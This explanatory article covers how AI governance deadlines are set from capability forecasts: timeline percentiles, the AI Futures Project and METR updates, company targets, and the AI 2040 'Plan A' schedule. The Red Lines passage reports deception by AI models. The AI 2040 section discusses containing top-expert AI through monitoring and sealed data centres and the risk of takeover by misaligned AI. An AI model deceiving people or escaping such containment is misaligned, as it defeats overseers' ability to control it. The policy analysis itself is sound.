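# Setting AI governance deadlines from forecasts of when capabilities will arrive

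## What is a forecast-anchored deadline?

On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, a coalition of scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition asking governments to agree on what AI systems must never do or be used for. The petitioners wanted the agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers defended that date partly with a forecast that AI systems might be able to copy themselves across the internet unaided by about 2027.

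The end of 2026 is therefore, at least in part, a forecast-anchored deadline, meaning a date for a rule, agreement or safeguard that someone has set by working back from the expected arrival of a capability. That capability is the threshold, which the measure should precede, and here it is self-replication. People write such dates into bills, treaty proposals, petitions and company safety plans, usually because they expect the measure to be useless, or much harder to adopt, once the threshold has been crossed. The main alternative is a trigger, a measured event or condition that brings a rule into force whenever it occurs. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes triggers for revising plans, such as the point at which AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. A trigger avoids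 a deadline's dependence on an accurate forecast, but it works only if somebody can measure the event in time.

### How forecasters express an arrival date

Most forecasters spread probability over many possible arrival years, because they don't think the evidence is strong enough to settle on one. This spread is called a timeline distribution. Here is an invented example that a forecaster might make at the end of 2026.

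| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 5% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 12% | 32% |
| 2031 | 10% | 42% |
| 2032 | 8% | 50% |
| 2033–2035 | 18% | 68% |
| 2036–2045 | 22% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | 100% |

A percentile is the date by which a forecast gives a stated chance of arrival. In the table, the 10th percentile is the end of 2028, the 50th (the median) is the end of 2032, and the 90th is the end of 2045. The most likely single year is 2030, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 32%. The forecast has no average arrival date because it includes some chance that the capability never arrives.

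Published forecasts tend to spread probability over many years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecast is for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "four years" because listeners misread it. An academic who names a year may mean the median, but most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Anyone who turns a distribution into one date in a bill or petition risks the same misreading.

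### Working back to a start date

The arithmetic is short:

latest start date = chosen arrival date − lead time − safety margin

The chosen arrival date is a percentile of the forecast distribution. Lead time is the time from starting work on a measure to having it in force. Slack is the time between the measure taking effect and the arrival of the capability it is meant to precede. The safety margin is the slack that planners decide in advance to keep, in case a vote is delayed or the capability arrives earlier than forecast. The deadline is the chosen arrival date minus the safety margin.

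Suppose a government wants a licensing law for the most capable AI systems. Officials expect to need a year to draft it, a year to pass it and a year to staff the regulator, and they want one more year of margin. If they use the median in the table, the end of 2032, the law has to be in force by the end of 2031 and drafting has to begin by the end of 2028. If they use the 10th percentile, both dates move four years earlier, to the end of 2027 and the end of 2024, so the date to begin drafting has already passed. They can still look for a faster route, give up the margin or accept a larger chance of being late.

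The same table also gives the chance that a measure comes too late. If F(t) is the probability that the capability has arrived by date t, a measure that officials begin at date s, with lead time L, comes too late with probability F(s + L). For example, work that starts at the end of 2026 and takes three years finishes at the end of 2029, and the chance that the capability arrives first is 20%. Ord reasons this way about writing books. A book needs about five years to have real impact, including the time spent finding a publisher and waiting for readers, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Ord once thought there was no time left for another book, but now considers that argument weaker than it had seemed.

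All of this assumes that a late measure has no value. Ord's reason is that plans that come to fruition after AI has transformed the world are likely to be badly disrupted. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on the blog Multiplier, challenges the assumption. It largely defers to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Asked when the important decisions about AI will fall, however, Greenblatt put only about 15% of their importance before 2029 and about 40% after 2036. On that view, the years after the capability arrives still matter a great deal, and its probable arrival before a plan is finished is a poor reason to drop the plan. Which side is right depends on the measure. A reporting duty for AI companies would keep some of its use if it came a year late. A ban on building something would keep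 much less once several companies had built it and copies were in circulation, so a hard deadline makes most sense for measures like the ban.

### Thresholds in common use

Forecasters predict dates for several thresholds, and they sometimes define the same term differently. Of the four most common thresholds, the Automated Coder is generally expected first. AI Futures Project defines it as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Superintelligence is the most demanding, and the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

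Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions and, for their own work, define it roughly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project require the level of top experts. Transformative AI is a threshold defined by effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky, who brought the term into use in 2016, meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord uses it to mean AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

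The deadline depends on which capability a plan targets, even when the same people supply the forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was the middle of 2028. A reader took the update's charts to imply even odds of top-expert AI by about July 2029, roughly a year later, and a reply confirmed this. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. The widest gap comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A law that ought to be in force four years before the milestone would be due in 2043 or 2112, depending on which of the two it targets.

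Sarma and colleagues attribute part of that gap to deployment, which full automation requires in addition to capability. They separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it affects productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after first adoption, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so policymakers should not count on a lag of decades. A measure's deadline depends on which of these moments it has to precede. Safeguards against theft or misuse of a dangerous system have to be ready when the capability first exists, because the system can do harm before its general release. Policy on schools and retraining can wait for signs in the labour market. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly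 with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

It is also unknown how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats them as separate thresholds but suggests, with low confidence, that progress is more likely either to stall before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. If this is right, a legislature that ties its deadlines to the forecast arrival of superintelligence, hoping for several extra years, may not get them.

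These thresholds are also vague at close range. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside: hikers can sensibly plan for it from the valley, but they cannot name the step at which they walked into it. Some writers already hold that current systems qualify as AGI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update asked how anyone would know that the Automated Coder had arrived, given that no company is likely to face the choice in the definition. A deadline can therefore be clear while people still dispute whether the event it was meant to precede has happened. The date also depends on the forecast's assumptions about regulation. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That suits legislators, who want to know how much time there is if nobody acts. A forecast that already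 allowed for regulation would give a later date, and legislators who relied on it would be counting on a delay from laws that do not yet exist.

### Four grounds for a date

A governance deadline can be based on when a capability is expected to arrive. It can also be based on when standards, test methods or a competent regulator will exist to make the rule workable. A deadline may also follow the political calendar of summits, elections and rotating presidencies. Some deadlines are round numbers, such as the end of a year or a decade, which people choose because they are easy to remember and sound resolute.

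One can usually tell these kinds of deadline apart by asking what news would change the date. If forecasters push back a capability's expected arrival by two years, a deadline based on arrival should move too, but one based on readiness should stay the same until the standards bodies report a delay. A deadline tied to a summit may need to change if the summit is cancelled, while hardly any news would affect one chosen because it is a round number.

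In practice, deadlines rest on mixed grounds, as in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Under the question "Why 2026?", the petition cites expert forecasts that put self-replicating AI in late 2025 at the earliest and in 2027 at the median. It adds that worrying behaviour, such as deception by AI models, has already appeared, and that political room for action is shrinking. Its next steps follow the diplomatic calendar, with an AI summit in India in February 2026, a UN dialogue in Geneva in July and the General Assembly after that. The deadline itself is the last day of a calendar year. The petition does not subtract a lead time from the forecasts. By those forecasts, an agreement in force at the end of 2026 would come at most a year before the median date and after the earliest one. It is also unclear what must be in place by the deadline. The petition demands operating red lines by then,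 but its next steps foresee only a resolution or a ministerial statement that would open the way to negotiations.

Others give even less reasoning for the same date. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers, cited it in an online discussion to show how quickly governments have to get organised. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, repeats it without giving a reason. The post argues that red lines need precise definitions and a working system of oversight, and that developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within the lines. If the deadline depended on readiness, this would argue for a later date. But the post says regulators should base the required level of safety on what humanity needs, as they do for nuclear power, and leave developers to find a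 way of meeting it. Many disputes over dates stem from this disagreement about whether a rule should wait until people can comply with it.

### Backcasting

A forecast-anchored deadline is a date for having certain AI rules in place, taken from a forecast of what others will build. Setting one involves reasoning back from the future, as in backcasting, a planning method John Robinson proposed in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He built on Amory Lovins's studies of alternative energy policy after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Planners using the method set policy goals, then determine how to meet them. In Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990), it covers changes 20 to 100 years ahead. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) breaks it into four steps: define the problem, describe a desirable future, trace paths between that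 future and the present, and pick the actions that would start things along them. The end years in the studies that paper compares are 2040, 2050 and a span from 2030 to 2050, which look more like conventions than results. Robinson's planners chose their future because they wanted it, however unlikely it looked on current trends, whereas people setting a forecast-anchored deadline choose only what the rules should be by the forecast date.

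## What do the forecasts say, and how much have they moved?

On 10 November 2026, less than three months after its previous forecast, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier by a year or more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

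| Threshold | Newest date |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Median October 2027, by a method from August |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Top-expert AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | No agreed date; estimates run from late 2027 to the mid-2030s |

The October 2027 figure comes from a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, in which a reader quoted the project's website. The figure predates the November forecast. An AI that can replace a research team can presumably replace the team's programmers too, so the November forecast also implies an Automated Coder by 2027.

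Dates for superintelligence vary the most. According to the technology vendor Apolo, Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was 2031, and Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, had a median in the mid-2030s. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, gives superintelligence in about a year only if AI can keep accelerating its own improvement through better software alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030.

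### Why the dates jumped in November

The largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing, computing power and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR's tentative estimate was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The conversion into a speed-up from AI alone is simple:

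speed-up due to AI = 1 + (share due to AI) × (pace − 1)

A pace slightly under twice the old one, with a share of 80%, gives a speed-up of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In their August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a speed-up of 1.7 is larger than it may sound. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers mainly improve the algorithms, so to double the pace of overall progress they have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally,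 progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore puts the present speed-up of labour at around tenfold, with a wide margin of error, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

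The weak point is the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. By the formula above, a pace of 1.4 times would mean a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3 times. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than most research.

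Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
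| Use Davidson's simple model | During 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Much of the data comes from Anthropic, so the agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks. The last date moves later if the forecasters keep only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because those runs grow more slowly.

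The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He also argues that forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. This argument has some merit. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, so part of the November jump reflects outsiders learning about a change that was already a year old.

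### From April 2025 to April 2026

The project's dates had already moved later and then earlier again. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, had made the same point at publication. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and the others' medians fell in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the scenario in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

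During the rest of 2025 the dates moved later. Lifland's median for top-expert AI went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The reasons included corrections to the group's forecasting model and signs that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In December the group replaced that model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

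Personal forecasts moved less than the model's. In April 2025 the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a threshold slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model and chose 2030, then later moved to early 2032, a shift of about two years.

In the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for top-expert AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence was METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of coding task, in time a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR had revised its measurements and found a steeper trend, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast growth. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon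 from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the rate of progress. The authors also cited the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue. They gave little weight to a further reason, which was that company researchers they respected kept predicting automation sooner than they did.

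### The August 2026 method

By the summer the group had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the growth in time horizons is accelerating. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had shown that this assumption alone could move the group's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

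In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two further methods and gave the most weight to one based on coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. The waiting time follows:

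months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a target speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to the amount above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. The table keeps the target at 20 and changes the other two inputs.

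| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | about 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | about 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 3.5 months | about 9 | Spring 2027 |

The lower bound comes from a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff survey's estimate is probably too high, since employees may overrate their own tools. The full model gives earlier dates than the simple formula does for the same inputs, partly because automated research speeds up AI progress as a whole.

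The second new method extrapolates the relationship between AI companies' revenue and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and scores were rising by about 15 points a year. Commenters on the project's blog objected that revenue can grow through adoption and financing without any gain in capability. Others doubted that you can infer much about AI working alone from how much it speeds up human programmers. One reply was that AI is taking over coding step by step, so the speed-up remains a fair proxy.

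Time horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been biased towards confirming their existing views. It said they tried not to look at results while choosing, but that Lifland had seen the output of the simple formula before settling the speed-up estimates. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Overall, the August dates were only slightly earlier than those of April.

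### Keeping pace with AI 2027

The group also had a second way to forecast, by comparing the actual pace of events with the scenario's detailed predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. By August the range was 70–90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it averaged them. At 75%, a development that took 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

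The August comparison found some large misses. The scenario had China consolidating its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026, but the comparison found no sign of this. One survey showed that public attention to AI had not grown as predicted. The speed-up of software research lagged well behind the other measures.

By November, the speed-up from AI had gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a pace of 1.7 in early November was about five months ahead of the scenario, which reaches that pace around April 2027. The August and November comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, but a reversal within three months shows how little outsiders knew about the speed of work inside the companies. Anyone who had slowed a schedule to 75% of the scenario's pace in August would have had to reconsider it in November.

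### Metaculus and the researcher surveys

Other forecasts have moved further, over longer periods. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the expected wait for AGI shrank from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog gave the Metaculus median on 4 September 2026 as February 2033, about six and a half years away. If both figures refer to the same question, the wait has since grown slightly. The September median came two months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it doesn't reflect the evidence that led other forecasters to revise their estimates in November.

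AI researchers' forecasts also changed abruptly. In the 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. The 2047 date is still widely quoted, but respondents gave it in 2023, before AI agents that can write and test code on their own came into common use, so it is a poor guide to what researchers would say in late 2026.

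Most forecasters who made recent predictions about AI expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd in predictions from March 2025.

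### The spread within one forecast

Ord reported that Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI had a median of 2030 and a range of more than 20 years. Every revision since has moved the median by less than that range. A commenter quoted figures showing that by August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028 and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 was 23%, compared with the 35–65% that the group gave in November. Even after a change that size, there was still a large chance that top-expert AI would not arrive before 2028.

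The spread also depends on how much uncertainty a forecaster includes. Using the speed-up method alone, the commenter puts the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at November 2026, the median at October 2027 and the 90th percentile at May 2031. That four-and-a-half-year range leaves out the possibility that the method itself is wrong. For the Superhuman AI Researcher, the same method gives April 2027, November 2028 and September 2036. The median is only 13 months later than the Automated Coder's, but the 90th percentile is more than five years later.

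The medians are also less precise than a specific month implies. The same commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's overall median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028, a month after the median for top-expert AI, even though a system that matches top experts at virtually everything should be able to do AI research.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

In August, the AI Futures Project settled on forecasting progress at full speed. Its members had previously worked from different assumptions. For example, its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns caused by regulation, while some members assumed no such slowdowns. Any difference between its earlier and later dates may therefore be partly due to the clearer assumption.

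The November forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same article calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies pause in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, the forecast will not have been wrong.

An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at full speed, and a 10% chance if governments or companies intervene. If the chance of intervention is 30%, the unconditional figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore publish quite different dates. Metaculus asks what will actually happen, so its forecasters should allow for intervention, and one of them commented on the project's blog that expectations of an AI pause had influenced forecasts of labour automation there.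 Grace and colleagues set a milder condition, asking researchers to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Anyone comparing dates from these sources should first check which assumption each one uses.

### Companies' own target dates

AI companies also announce target dates for capabilities. These differ from forecasts because a company can put more money and staff into meeting a target, redefine it or decide not to pursue it. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set targets of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

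The first goal has come due, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached it by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

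Later figures from OpenAI show how much the achievement depends on that definition. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An intern with that record can be useful under direction, but a system working alone would fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the September goal was much less demanding than the Superhuman AI Researcher or even the Automated Coder.

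OpenAI still gives March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher, which it describes as working under human supervision. Lifland and colleagues expect a more capable system, one that can replace the whole research team, to arrive sooner. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules at about the time OpenAI announced its progress.

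Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence in 2026 or 2027. With 2026 nearly over, no company has announced a system that does so in every area, but the prediction also covers 2027. According to Cotra, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress, which requires the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of AI. Meeting that threshold would still fall far short of surpassing people at everything.

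In Todd's scoring, company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. It would have worked fairly well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. OpenAI's September goal fits the faster end of that range, at least by the company's own measure. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, so it offers little guidance on a date set more than two years ahead, such as March 2028.

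## How do plans work back from an expected arrival to a date?

The most detailed timetable based on such forecasts is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that runs year by year from 2027. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China agree to slow down and delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the project puts the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%. The project wrote a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals turn out not to work once somebody tries to set out in detail how they would succeed. Because the story has dates, its writers also have to fit each measure into the time available.

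### From the 2030 forecast to a 2029 agreement

The starting year is a median. When the project began, its lead author, Thomas Larsen, gave roughly even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by 2030. According to Hamamoto, in the branch where nobody slows down, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030, the Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2030, top-expert AI in late 2030 and superintelligence in early 2031. The group's own announcement puts superintelligence in 2030, a few months earlier.

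A planner working back from the forecast would subtract lead times from early 2030. The scenario's dates seem to come from the American political calendar instead. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the president offers China a deal, which China accepts. Lifland's comparison of Plan A with its alternatives also starts every plan in early 2029. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the host describes a decision that a president faces in 2028 or 2029. The election therefore fixes the date of the agreement, and the forecast only shows whether that date is early enough, which in the scenario it is by about a year.

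A year is very little time, because nobody yet has the equipment to check what goes on inside another country's data centres. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that engineers would need one to two years to get this equipment ready. If they started only when a new president took office in January 2029, they would finish between early 2030 and early 2031. According to the scenario's forecast, the Automated Coder would already exist by then, and superintelligence might too.

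The plan closes this gap by starting with crude measures. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip), which cost about $100 million, declare their purchases. Analysts from many countries review the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029 each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Meanwhile all new training stops, although companies may keep running their existing models. Checking that nobody is training a model is easier than checking that training is safe, so the pause can begin before the better equipment exists. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives the same order, with chip declarations first, then the pause, then negotiations. Research resumes in 2030 under permanent rules.

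The pause thus substitutes for lead time that the election calendar doesn't allow. In September the group also recommended starting verification research immediately, before any deal. That would remove the longest technical item from the schedule. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost only a few billion dollars.

The political step is harder to prepare in advance. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that by 2028 politicians would have to accept that superintelligence is near and that AI policy cannot be separated from the rivalry with China. A candidate who was merely worried about AI might promise to take over the AI companies, which is easier to explain to voters. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful. It predicts that AI itself will make political decisions more thoughtful on roughly the scenario's timetable, but describes this change as coming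 only just in time in the scenario.

### Why superintelligence waits until 2040

After 2029 the dates depend more on what governments allow than on what AI companies could build. The two countries set a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. They also steer companies towards larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. At this pace, AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035 instead of late 2030, and the countries then stop raising the ceiling.

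They stop there because the authors think that guards, monitoring and sealed data centres can still contain AI of about that level, but not superintelligence. The contained AIs spend the following years on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Lifland estimates that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in a race, and would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals from 25% to 72%, though he has little confidence in the exact figures. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

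Nobody knows whether alignment will take five years, though. Kokotajlo says in the interview that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said that the story would stretch over more years if alignment took longer. If containment failed at top-expert level, the countries would have to stop at a lower level of capability. Alexander says that the jump to superintelligence comes soon after 2040 only "for narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

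There is also pressure not to wait too long. Alexander gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two:

- Arms control agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.
- A country that hid 1.5% of its computing power could use it to build dangerous AI, which the group calculates would take more than ten years.
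- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could no longer find everyone who had one.

One reader of the scenario's branch on a secret Chinese project took it to mean that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The AI Futures Project replied that the project is slow because it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. If it took until 2044, a handover in 2040 would leave roughly four years of slack. The group also expects reliable lie detectors to have ruled out secret projects by then, which would remove this limit. The reviewer gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time.

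The 2040 date is based on a guess at how long alignment will take, which has to be shorter than the guess at how long the agreement will last. The plan allows the date to slip if the research goes badly, but a long delay would risk the agreement breaking down.

### If the arrival date moves

The table shows the no-slowdown forecast moved two years earlier, with the Automated Coder arriving in early 2028 and superintelligence in early 2029. It also shows the forecast moved ten years later.

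| Date and step | What the date rests on | Two years earlier | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028–2029: election, then an offer to China | The US election calendar | Breaks: superintelligence arrives as the president takes office | Weak: little pressure for a deal |
| 2029: declare chips, pause training | Time needed to count chips and fit monitors | Breaks unless governments start by 2027 | Declarations still useful, pause hard to justify |
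| 2030: research resumes under inspection | One to two years to build the equipment | Breaks unless engineers start now | Holds, with years to spare |
| 2032: cap on robots | Forecast of very fast economic growth | Too late | Not yet needed |
| 2035: stop at top-expert AI | Forecast of progress under the ceiling | Holds as a rule, date moves | Holds as a rule, date moves |
| 2040: hand over to trusted AIs | Time for alignment, and the life of the deal | Holds only if there is a deal | Breaks if the deal has lapsed |

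The two-year shift is no longer hypothetical. On 30 September Kokotajlo repeated to a US Senate subcommittee the forecast of even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, a system of controls that a president started in January 2029 and finished a year later would more likely than not come too late. The group's November forecast puts the date earlier still, about three years before the scenario's and more than a year before the next president takes office.

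By then the group had already begun to reorder its steps. In August it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and bring in China later. Slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and leaked algorithms. According to Hamamoto, the suggestions include a temporary pause, a minimum share of computing power for customers and safety research, and a limit on the risk that outside assessors would accept. Another would allow companies to automate research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

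The nine-month rule contains no calendar date, so Congress would not have to rewrite it when a forecast changed. Only one government would have to adopt it. But Congress would still have to pass it before 2029, which is unlikely given the scenario's politics, in which Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little.

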